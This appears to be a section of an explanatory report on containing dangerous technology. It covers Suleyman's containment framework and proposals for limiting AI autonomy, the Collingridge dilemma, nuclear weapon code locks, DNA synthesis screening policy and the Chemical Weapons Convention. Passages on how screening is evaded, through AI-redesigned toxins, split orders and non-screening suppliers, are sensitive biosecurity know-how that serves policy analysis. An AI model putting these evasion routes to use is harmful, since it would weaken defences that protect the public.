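# Containing Dangerous Technology: How Technical, Legal, Cultural and Political Controls Work Together

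## What it means to contain a technology

Containment is a society's ability to limit a technology, and if necessary to stop it, at any stage from research to everyday use. Governments and scientists have tried to contain nuclear weapons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and experiments on human embryos, and they now face the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI). *The Coming Wave* (2023), which Mustafa Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar, is built around the idea of containment and deals mainly with AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI.

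Suleyman defines containment in two ways in his book *The Coming Wave*. Boston's review, also titled *The Coming Wave*, quotes him describing it as a set of "interlinked and mutually reinforcing technical, cultural, legal, and political mechanisms" that keep technology under a society's control during exponential change. In a passage from the book reprinted in Rowe's *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), he instead defines it as a society's ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down" a technology, whether it is still in development or already in public use. A country may have the mechanisms, such as safety standards, a statute, a disapproving public and a ministry, without the ability to stop a technology. Suleyman fears this is the case with AI. In the book's opening pages, reproduced in Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024), he concedes that even curbing the present wave of technology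 looks impossible, but argues that societies must find a way.

### How it differs from related terms

Containment can include a ban but doesn't require one. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman gave passenger aircraft as an example of successful containment and credited "an extremely strict licensing regime", which regulated flying without prohibiting it. His book also rejects a general moratorium on new technology, because he thinks living standards depend on continued invention.

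Ordinary regulation is narrower than containment because it supplies only the legal part. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an essay drawn from the book, Suleyman (2023) calls regulation essential but lists its limits. It does not stop accidents or determined criminals, replace the money at stake, or give a government a reason to give up a technology that a rival state is pursuing. Regulators also tend to write rules for the previous technology, because they can regulate only what they anticipate.

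Nonproliferation means keeping a capability from spreading to new actors. It can succeed completely while those who already have the capability keep it and continue building. Containment also covers what these existing holders do. Resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from misuse, reduces harm without restricting access to the capability. A hospital with good backups survives a malware attack, but criminals can get the malware as easily as before.

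"Containment" also has an older political meaning, as the name of a Cold War strategy. Rein's *The New Containment* traces the strategy to a 1947 *Foreign Affairs* article in which George Kennan urged the West to confront Soviet expansion. Suleyman told Axios that he doesn't regard technology as an adversary like the Soviet Union, though he wants an equally long-term plan. The analogy is also limited because Cold War containment relied on deterring governments that wanted to survive, and a technology has no government to deter.

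Computer scientists say an AI system is contained when it runs in a sealed test environment with no access to the outside world, which is one kind of technical control. Suleyman warns against thinking of containment as a "magic box" of this sort, though he accepts that rogue malware or a dangerous pathogen might need one.

### The four layers, in a car

The four kinds of control are layers of a combined regime, and an ordinary car is subject to all of them. Technical controls are physical or software features that make an unwanted act harder, impossible or visible, such as brakes, speed limiters and the number plates that let cameras identify vehicles. Legal controls are binding rules backed by sanctions, such as driving licence requirements, blood alcohol limits and the safety standards a new model must meet before its maker may sell it.

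Cultural controls are shared beliefs about what is unacceptable, enforced by conscience, colleagues or public opinion. Drunk driving carries a stigma in many countries, so a host may take a drunk guest's keys even when no police are nearby. Political controls are the power and institutions through which a society adopts, pays for, enforces and revises the other controls. For cars, these include a transport ministry with a budget and a parliament willing to lower a speed limit even when drivers object.

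Cars also show that a society contains particular harms of a technology and may miss others. According to the passage in Rowe, early motor car enthusiasts expected cars to improve the environment by ridding the streets of horse dung. They had no conception of global warming. Over the following century, societies introduced many controls on crashes but left carbon dioxide from exhaust largely unregulated for most of that time.

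Suleyman's definition does not treat economic incentives as a separate layer, whereas Lawrence Lessig's older scheme counts the market as a constraint alongside law, norms and technical design. Under Suleyman's four headings, an economic instrument belongs to whichever layer creates it: a fuel tax is a legal control, a subsidy for buses is a political decision, and an insurance premium that rises after a crash works because the law makes insurance compulsory. These instruments support containment, but many other economic incentives work against all four layers. The book cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and Boston reports Suleyman's view that prospects on this scale make the rush hard to interrupt.

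### When control can act

Suleyman's phrase about any stage of development or deployment is more useful when divided into five stages. At the research stage, a funder can refuse to pay for an experiment, or a journal can withhold a recipe. At the production stage, an authority can license factories or restrict a choke point, meaning a scarce input or production step that few actors control. Controls on transfer include export permits and checks on buyers, and controls on use include speed limits and operators' licences. The final stage, the aftermath, includes recalls, compensation and accident investigations, which come too late to protect the first victims but can help improve the rules at earlier stages.

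A control must usually reach more people as a technology moves from research to production to use. A few laboratories do the research, some dozens of factories may make the product, and millions of people use it. Early control is far easier on that count, but early on, people also know least about what they ought to control.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made this difficulty famous in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In its early stages a technology is open to control, but too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify the effort. By the time the harms are apparent, in the words that Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote from the book, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge never set this out as a formal dilemma, so Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, did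 it for him. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A technology is either at an early or at a late stage of development.
2. If it is early, nobody knows which changes to make.
3. If it is late, the changes are hard to make.
4. So at either stage society faces an undesirable result.

The logic is sound, so any dispute has to be with the premises. The first leaves out a middle period in which some harms are visible and few interests are entrenched, and several of the later writers whom Genus and Stirling discuss place their hopes in that period. The second premise is false in some cases. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how many experts warned of the likely health effects of leaded petrol at an American hearing in 1925, when the product was new to the market. The gradual phase-out began in the 1970s, so control was missing for roughly half a century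 despite the early warning.

The third premise rests on what Collingridge called entrenchment. People adjust their work, habits and investments to a technology, and those who profit from it organise to defend it. He argued that competition makes this worse because rival firms or states concentrate on improving the dominant design and stop looking for alternatives. Experts who owe their position to the technology tend to shield it from criticism. Planners can also entrench it by accident. For example, an electricity authority builds power stations for a generous forecast of demand, and customers adapt to the plentiful supply until demand matches the forecast.

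Since nobody can foresee every harm, Collingridge argued that a society should prefer technologies whose mistakes it can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision the control cost, and advised choosing options with low fixed costs where the control cost is unknown. Many small units are safer in this respect than a few huge ones with long lead times and specialised infrastructure, although the society gives up some economies of scale. Collingridge said much less about who should decide. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted affected people to have a voice but never explained how to identify them or how they would prevail against stronger interests.

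The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that four decades of experience refute the extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A novel factory, for example, still emits known pollutants, which regulators already have instruments to control. Control usually comes late (millions of dirty cars reached the roads before anyone cleaned them up), but it does catch up. Nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma, has accidents that are hard to predict, but it turned out to be manageable because the reactors are few, competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several independent safeguards.

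According to the article, catching up counts as success only where natural processes leave enough time for it. The article also identifies three kinds of risk that societies have handled badly: those that work through a newly discovered mechanism, those that depend mainly on how people and institutions respond to the technology, and those that come from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. AI closely fits the third description.

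### Nine questions about a technology

Suleyman offers nine questions for judging, before a technology becomes entrenched, how easy it would be to contain. The table applies them to nuclear weapons, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer) and highly capable AI models. A few of the answers are Suleyman's own, including that nuclear weapons have a single purpose, that CFCs had substitutes and that advanced chips are scarce. The rest extend his reasoning.

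| Question | Nuclear weapon | CFC refrigerant | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose or specific? | Specific | A few industrial uses | General-purpose |
| Moving from atoms to bits? | No | No | Yes, though it runs on physical chips |
| Are price and complexity falling? | Slowly | Already cheap | Fast |
| Are alternatives ready? | Few, for a state that wants a deterrent | Yes | For some narrow tasks |
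| Asymmetric impact? | Yes: one bomb can destroy a city | No: the damage builds up from mass use | Yes, if a small group can do large harm |
| Autonomous? | No | No | Increasingly |
| Large strategic advantage? | Yes | No | Yes, military and economic |
| Favours offence or defence? | Offence, though owners value it for deterrence | Neither | Both |
| Resource or engineering constraints? | Severe: enriched uranium or plutonium | Moderate: chemical plants | High for training, low for copying |

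The CFC looks containable on almost every row. The nuclear weapon is a mixed case, because it has great strategic value but requires scarce material. The AI model looks hard to contain on nearly every row. The one clear exception is its dependence on specialised chips, which Suleyman expects to help only in the near term. This dependence also helps less once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original did.

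Suleyman doesn't weight the questions or score the answers, so the list cannot settle a close case. CFCs were cheap and simple to make, which should have made them hard to control according to the third question, but the existence of substitutes mattered more. Developers can also change some of the answers by building a narrow system instead of a general one, or by keeping a person in charge of each decision. Suleyman recommends both. The questions are therefore advice to designers and funders as much as a forecast. They are most useful at the early stage, when Collingridge thought people knew least, because they cover properties that people can often observe before the first serious accident.

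### Ten steps and the layers they belong to

The last chapter of *The Coming Wave* proposes ten steps for containing technology. Suleyman arranges them in concentric circles, starting with the relatively few people who build the technology and widening to the general public. The steps are unevenly distributed across technical, legal, cultural and political controls.

Most of the technical work comes in the first three steps. The first is safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, with safety built into products from the start. The second is audits, because a safety measure is of little use if nobody can verify that it works. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that a party follows a rule. The third step uses choke points, above all the concentrated supply of advanced chips, to slow development and give regulators and developers of defensive technology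 more time. The choke points are technical, but Suleyman has in mind using them through export controls, which are law.

The sixth and seventh steps cover most of the law and politics. Governments should license the developers of the most advanced systems, hire and pay enough technical staff to understand what they are licensing, and build some of the technology themselves. Alliances should produce a treaty for the new technologies comparable to the nuclear one. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) object in *The Coming Wave*, a review for a military journal, that Suleyman still relies too heavily on the nation-state. They argue that no single state can expect to contain capabilities that almost anyone may eventually use, so states would have to give up some sovereignty. Suleyman does say that no government can manage alone, but he leaves open how much sovereignty states would have to give up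 under a treaty.

On the cultural side, the fourth step is for critics of technology to join the people who build it. The eighth is for companies to report their failures openly and for researchers to resist the rush to publish. Popular movements, the ninth step, start as cultural and become political when they put pressure on governments. The fifth step, new forms of company that combine profit with a public purpose, does not fit naturally into any of the four layers because of the gap in the definition noted earlier.

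The tenth step, coherence, belongs to no single layer because it concerns how the layers relate. The measures must form a virtuous circle and "not a gap-filled cacophony of competing programs", in the wording quoted by *AI's Wave*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, who wrote the review, find many of the proposals naive. Still, coherence is the step that gives the word "interlinked" in the definition a practical meaning. For example, auditors can find that a model is dangerous, but this changes nothing unless a licensing authority has the legal power and staff to act, and political support when the developer protests. If the other nine steps were run as separate programmes, each could be reasonable and the audit could still lead to no action.

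### Humanist superintelligence

Two years after the book, Suleyman returned to the subject as head of a new research group at Microsoft, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). It proposes building AI that far exceeds human ability in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, while keeping real limits on its autonomy. The term "superintelligence" usually refers more broadly to a system that far exceeds human performance in every field.

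The proposal tries to change AI's answers to two of the nine questions, from general to specific and from autonomous to supervised. Suleyman says that such systems pose less severe containment problems. As evidence that a narrow system can still be useful, he cites his company's diagnostic software, which by Microsoft's own account solved 85 percent of very hard published medical cases, against about 20 percent for doctors. That result does not test whether such a system can be controlled.

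The essay also separates two tasks that the book's broad definition tends to blur. Containing a system, he now writes, means securing and controlling it, while aligning it means making it care enough about people not to harm them. This sense of containment is narrower and closer to an engineer's, but he keeps the social side by insisting that every laboratory, start-up and government is responsible for the work. He adds that the work never ends, because a system that keeps improving itself would need containing again after each improvement.

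It is unclear whether a company can keep to such limits on its own. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, but the announcement also marked the company's entry into the competition. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's agreement with the AI company OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all tasks, and had capped the computing power it could use to train a model. A voluntary limit on how Microsoft designs its AI has therefore replaced a binding limit on what it could build. Sceptics quoted in Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* doubt that safety pledges can survive pressure from shareholders and less cautious rivals. Suleyman partly concedes this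 in his essay, which describes a collective action problem in which developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and operate more freely than those who accept limits.

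## Technical controls: choke points, locks and screening

A technical control can restrict an input that a technology needs, block an act through the design of the device, or reveal an act to someone who can respond. The coded lock on American nuclear weapons blocks an act. Screening DNA orders does all three, and its history shows how much a technical control depends on the institutions that run it.

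### What each method needs

A choke point works only if the technology requires an input that buyers cannot replace with a substitute, few actors supply that input, and newcomers would find it slow or expensive to become suppliers. Suppliers must also be able to tell a dangerous purchase from an ordinary one; otherwise they can only sell to everybody or to nobody. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet these conditions well, so international safeguards concentrate on them. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, but a seller cannot tell from the chip what a buyer will do with it. Restricting sales can also weaken a choke point, because it gives excluded buyers a reason to develop their own supply.

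A block built into a device works only if it is too hard for the people it restrains to remove. A mechanic can disconnect a car's speed limiter in an afternoon, so the limiter stops only drivers who don't care enough to have it disconnected. Most blocks must also open for authorised users, so somebody has to decide who those users are and give them the key.

Visibility requires a trace that instruments or records can pick up, someone to examine it, and an authority to act on the finding. Air-sampling stations can detect a banned gas, for example, but an authority still has to close the factory that emits it.

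### The coded lock on nuclear weapons

In the late 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons with its European allies for use on their aircraft and missiles. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody. When members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases in 1960, they found allied fighters on alert, carrying American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. He could hardly have stopped a determined pilot, let alone officers carrying out a coup.

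American weapons laboratories had a remedy, the permissive action link, which is a switch inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the links for American weapons assigned to NATO. The early ones were fairly simple combination locks. Later versions took longer codes and disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts.

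Many military commanders resisted because they feared that the lock might jam, or the code might not arrive, in the few minutes when they needed the weapon. The worry was reasonable, since any lock that makes unauthorised use less likely also adds a way for authorised use to fail. The Navy argued that a submerged submarine could not count on receiving a code, and its submarine-launched missiles went without the links throughout the Cold War.

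The link depends on an institution that holds the codes apart from the weapons. If the crew keeps the code beside the bomb, the lock protects against thieves but not the crew. If only one distant office has the code, an enemy can disable the whole arsenal by destroying that office. The institution therefore has to generate the codes, change them, store copies in several places and deliver them quickly to the right people.

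Commanders who dislike a lock can also defeat it by the way they administer it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the code for a similar lock on those missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that it would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the locks provided no control for years even though the hardware worked.

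Even a well-run lock mainly delays a thief. A skilled team that kept a stolen weapon long enough might dismantle it and reuse the nuclear material, so a locked weapon still needs guards and a force able to recover it.

### Why DNA orders are a choke point

Biologists who need a particular gene often send its sequence as a text file to a company, which builds the DNA chemically, one nucleotide at a time, and posts it to them. In double-stranded DNA, the nucleotides form base pairs. Checking these orders is called nucleic acid synthesis screening, because DNA and its chemical relative RNA are both nucleic acids.

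*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes three events that drew attention to the danger. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York announced that they had built live poliovirus from published sequence data and commercially available DNA. In 2006, a reporter for the *Guardian* used an invented company name to order a 78-base-pair piece of the smallpox genome, delivered to a house in London. The piece was harmless, since the whole genome has about 185,000 base pairs, but the order showed how little some suppliers checked. In 2018, Canadian researchers published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that many experts had thought too large and awkward to build.

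The argument for controlling DNA synthesis is that nearly every other step relies on information or ordinary equipment. Anyone can read a published genome, and many laboratories own incubators. In *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the choke point with the most leverage over biological threats, arguing that almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen requires synthetic nucleic acids and that few companies and countries can supply the complex ones. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also regard the step that turns a digital sequence into physical material as the key place to intercept misuse.

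Some biologists think the danger is smaller than this suggests. Epstein and colleagues record the objection that building a working pathogen takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn at the bench rather than from a manual. There are also other ways to obtain a pathogen. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a report in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These objections lower the expected benefit of screening, but it still has value because an attacker who has to find another route needs more skill and time.

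### From order to refusal

Screening starts with the customer. According to Epstein and colleagues, the main industry consortium adopted a protocol in 2009 under which buyers give their shipping address, institution, country, phone number and email address, and the company checks their names against government lists. American guidance adds warning signs, such as an unclear identity, an unusual payment method or a stated purpose that doesn't fit the buyer's job.

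The company's software then compares the sequence with a curated database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and usually also with a general reference collection such as GenBank, the public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health. It has to compare proteins as well as DNA, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. DNA has two strands, and a cell can read each in groups of three nucleotides from three starting points, so the software translates each order in all six ways and compares the resulting proteins.

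Under the 2010 US guidance, a DNA order raised concern if its sequence most closely matched a regulated organism or toxin. This "best match" rule reduced false alarms, since many genes in dangerous microbes also occur in harmless relatives. But because it relied on a list of regulated agents, it did little to catch dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms.

When the software flags an order, a human expert reviews it and accepts it, rejects it or asks the customer for more information, such as what the DNA is for and whether their institution does that kind of work. Consortium members supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine research laboratories. If doubts remain, the company refuses the order and can report it to the FBI. It keeps records for eight years so that investigators can trace past purchases.

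Expert review is the expensive part of screening, and its cost relative to the price of DNA has risen as DNA has become cheaper. In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to drop expert review and rely on automatic comparison with a fixed list. Critics objected that the cheaper method would catch less than many companies' existing checks, and the two manufacturers withdrew the plan within months.

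### The consortium and its share of the market

Later that year GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still sets the industry's main screening protocol. The founders of an earlier industry group had said openly that one of their motives was to get sensible regulation in place before anything bad happened. They disliked a 2004 smallpox law worded so broadly that it arguably covered the vaccine virus.

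The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This industry estimate measures output of long, gene-length DNA, a market that a few large companies dominate. But a map by the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, in a copy on Longterm Wiki, lists more than 700 companies in 81 countries that provide synthetic nucleic acids, including resellers and makers of synthesis machines. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, while the smaller ones did so inconsistently. An attacker can choose a small supplier, so the large companies' share of output overstates the protection from screening.

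Membership is also voluntary. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the consortium as useful but dependent on its members' word. He runs a DNA company that already screens, so he would gain from a law that put the same costs on his competitors. But RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* supports his reasoning on general economic grounds. A company that screens pays the whole cost while society receives the benefit, so even companies that believe in screening have less reason to keep paying for it.

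### The law at the end of 2026

*Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) reported that no country legally required synthesis orders to be screened. The United States had come closest. It issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023 to cover RNA, single-stranded DNA and pieces as short as 50 nucleotides. In 2024 it told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they were following a new screening framework.

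That requirement was due to take effect in April 2025, but the new administration had already revoked the order behind it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised or replacement framework within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 August with nothing issued. According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, this left suppliers unsure which standards applied.

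The US government issued its replacement for the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also test the suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework accepted their own declarations. A researcher who violates the policy can lose all federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

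The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 percent of American human-pathogen research receives no federal funding. A future administration can revise the policy, and Congress may not provide the money NIST needs to carry out its duties. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have the funds to do so much work so quickly.

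Britain has chosen guidance without penalties, and the European Union is still negotiating a law. The comparison below draws on NTI and on Mehta and Hopkins.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Who is covered | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy, November 2026 | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Condition of funding; in full force from October 2027 |
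| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | All suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027; fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including private ones | Stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification |
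| China | No national policy | None by law | Some large companies screen as consortium members |

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* resembles the American guidance of 2023, with some additions, such as advising suppliers to ask customers to update their details every 18 months. Within the EU, national laws are uneven. France has added synthetic nucleic acids to its lists of controlled pathogens and toxins but, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, has not told suppliers how to screen orders.

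A law covering every American supplier of synthetic DNA has support from both parties and much of the industry. The Senate bill described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed in June, also calls for mandatory screening. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the letter's supporters included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A rule on DNA suppliers puts very little burden on AI developers, so their support is weak evidence of how they would treat limits on their own products.

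### How well the software works

Requiring every supplier to screen orders helps only if the screening works well. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) compared several screening tools on the same set of sequences. When the tools disagreed, usually one tool differed from all the rest. The researchers traced the differences to the tools' methods and to their definitions of a "sequence of concern", the usual term for DNA that should trigger a review. Some apparent errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as dangerous. The new American policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining a common list.

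AI poses a different problem, because software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss a protein that an AI design program has altered. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening tools on more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern. The tools missed many of them, and some performed much worse than others. After software updates, the tools flagged on average about 97 percent of the versions that the researchers judged most likely to keep their harmful function.

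The test took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked. As the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes, the software's suppliers released fixes before the study appeared, but software that passes today can fail against next year's design tools. Mehta and Hopkins argue for standards based on what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. Such standards should last longer, but they require scientists to predict function from sequence. An American scientific panel judged in 2010 that nobody could yet predict the ability to cause disease in this way.

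Tests of software also leave out the human steps. A dangerous order can still ship if the software flags it but a hurried employee accepts a poor explanation. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a fuller test in which an engineering-biology consortium places orders through customers of varying credibility and observes how suppliers check and follow up.

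### Where the controls give way

Physical materials are easier to control than information. A company can refuse to ship a molecule, and each additional molecule requires chemicals, equipment and delivery, while copying a file requires none of these. Scientists determined the poliovirus sequence in 1981, and no authority can withdraw it now. ChinaTalk notes that China's AI developers release many of their models openly, which makes the models' built-in safeguards harder to enforce and leaves synthesis as one of the few remaining points of control.

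A complete database of dangerous DNA sequences would help suppliers screen orders, but a leaked copy would help attackers. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore encrypts both the database and the orders before comparing them, which also keeps customers' commercial secrets private.

Benchtop synthesisers threaten the choke point because they make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. The 2026 American policy therefore puts the control in the machine, which must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Like a permissive action link, this control blocks the device until an outside institution releases it, and both controls fail if the owner can bypass the block. The requirement also applies only to new machines. Gronvall points out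 that many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these older machines but doesn't require it.

Even without such a machine, a buyer could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them would see the whole. Kevin Esvelt of MIT raises this objection to the new policy in 王's report. In 2004, George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, had proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other companies. The new policy partly does this by requiring screening tools to report flagged orders to federal authorities, but orders that look innocent on their own would still go unreported.

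A control that only some suppliers adopt also moves risk to the others. Screening delays orders and sometimes loses sales, so a company that skips it can offer faster service and lower prices, and can also attract dishonest customers. National rules can have the same effect across borders. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count, and a customer refused in one country can try another. American rules could counter this because the American market is so large. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that it accounts for 30 to 40 percent of world purchases, and that requiring every supplier selling there to screen could cover roughly half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep their American customers. The present policy gives them that incentive only for federally funded buyers.

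IFP argues that screening can work if about 80 percent of suppliers take part and attackers can't tell which ones don't. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, adopt a similar goal for 2030 and add a requirement that 90 percent of suppliers catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. On the IBBIS count of 700 companies, 80 percent coverage would leave about 140 that don't screen. The plan therefore relies heavily on keeping their identities secret. Certification makes this harder, because American researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a list of those suppliers would also help attackers narrow their search for an uncertified one.

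## Legal controls: bans, licences and inspection

The new American policy on DNA orders is enforced only through federal funding. Most legal controls apply more widely, because a state can fine or imprison people and close down organisations whether or not it funds them. Legal controls take six main forms.

| Form | Whom it binds | Stage at which it acts | What triggers the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
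| Ban | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Any, from research to use | The forbidden act, even if nobody comes to harm |
| Licence | People and companies that want to carry out a controlled activity | Before production or use, and for as long as the licence lasts | Acting without a licence or breaking its conditions |
| Liability | Usually the maker, owner or operator | Aftermath, though fear of a lawsuit acts earlier | Harm that a claimant can trace to the defendant |
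| Disclosure duty | Those who hold information the state needs | Any | Silence or a false report |
| Export control | Sellers and shippers | Transfer | Shipping a controlled item without a permit |
| Treaty | States that have joined | Any | A breach, if the other parties choose to act on it |

Courts can apply a ban fairly easily, since they only have to establish that the forbidden act took place, but a ban removes useful applications along with harmful ones. A licence preserves the useful applications if officials understand them well enough to judge each applicant. Strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm even without fault, can work when nobody foresaw the harm, so it helps at the early stage that worried Collingridge. But a company can lose only what it has, so an uninsured firm worth $10 million faces the same maximum loss whether its product kills a hundred people or a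 million. A disclosure duty prevents harm only indirectly, but regulators can't enforce the other rules against activities they don't know about.

Export controls work poorly if a refused buyer can go to another country. Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s, using ingredients it had bought largely from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to coordinate their controls. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of a mustard gas ingredient. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, about twenty years after the trade began.

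A treaty binds governments, so it applies to a chemist or a company only through national law. India's statute on chemical weapons, published by Indian Kanoon, copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word. The chemical and biological weapons treaties show how much a treaty's effectiveness depends on its provisions besides the ban.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

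The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring chemical weapons, and requires owners to destroy their stocks. It has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Every toxic chemical, including any not yet invented, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and domestic policing. A waterworks may therefore hold chlorine, but putting it in a bomb makes it a chemical weapon. Police may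 use tear gas on rioters, though its use in battle is banned.

Inspectors cannot directly observe what a chemical is intended for, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, the mustard gas ingredient that van Anraat sold, which manufacturers also use in ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics. The schedules determine what a state must declare and how closely inspectors check it, but the ban applies to unlisted chemicals too.

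The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires each new party to submit its declarations within 30 days. OPCW inspectors then watch the destruction of declared weapons and make routine visits to declared chemical plants, where they compare the equipment and records with the declaration and may take samples. The budget for 2027 provides for a return to 241 industry inspections a year, according to the *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so inspectors will not visit most of them in a given year.

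The convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections, which any party may demand anywhere on another party's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment or documents unrelated to the accusation. Only the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No state has ever requested one. An accuser risks exposing its intelligence sources, and it helps to clear the suspect if the inspectors find nothing.

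### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden ones

Eight states declared that they had chemical weapons, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States in July 2023. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of the world's entire declared stockpile, 72,304 tonnes.

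Destroying chemical weapons took much longer than planned. The United States originally had ten years and took 26, and the other parties extended its deadline instead of punishing it. China says that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War, as the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). The next deadline is in 2027.

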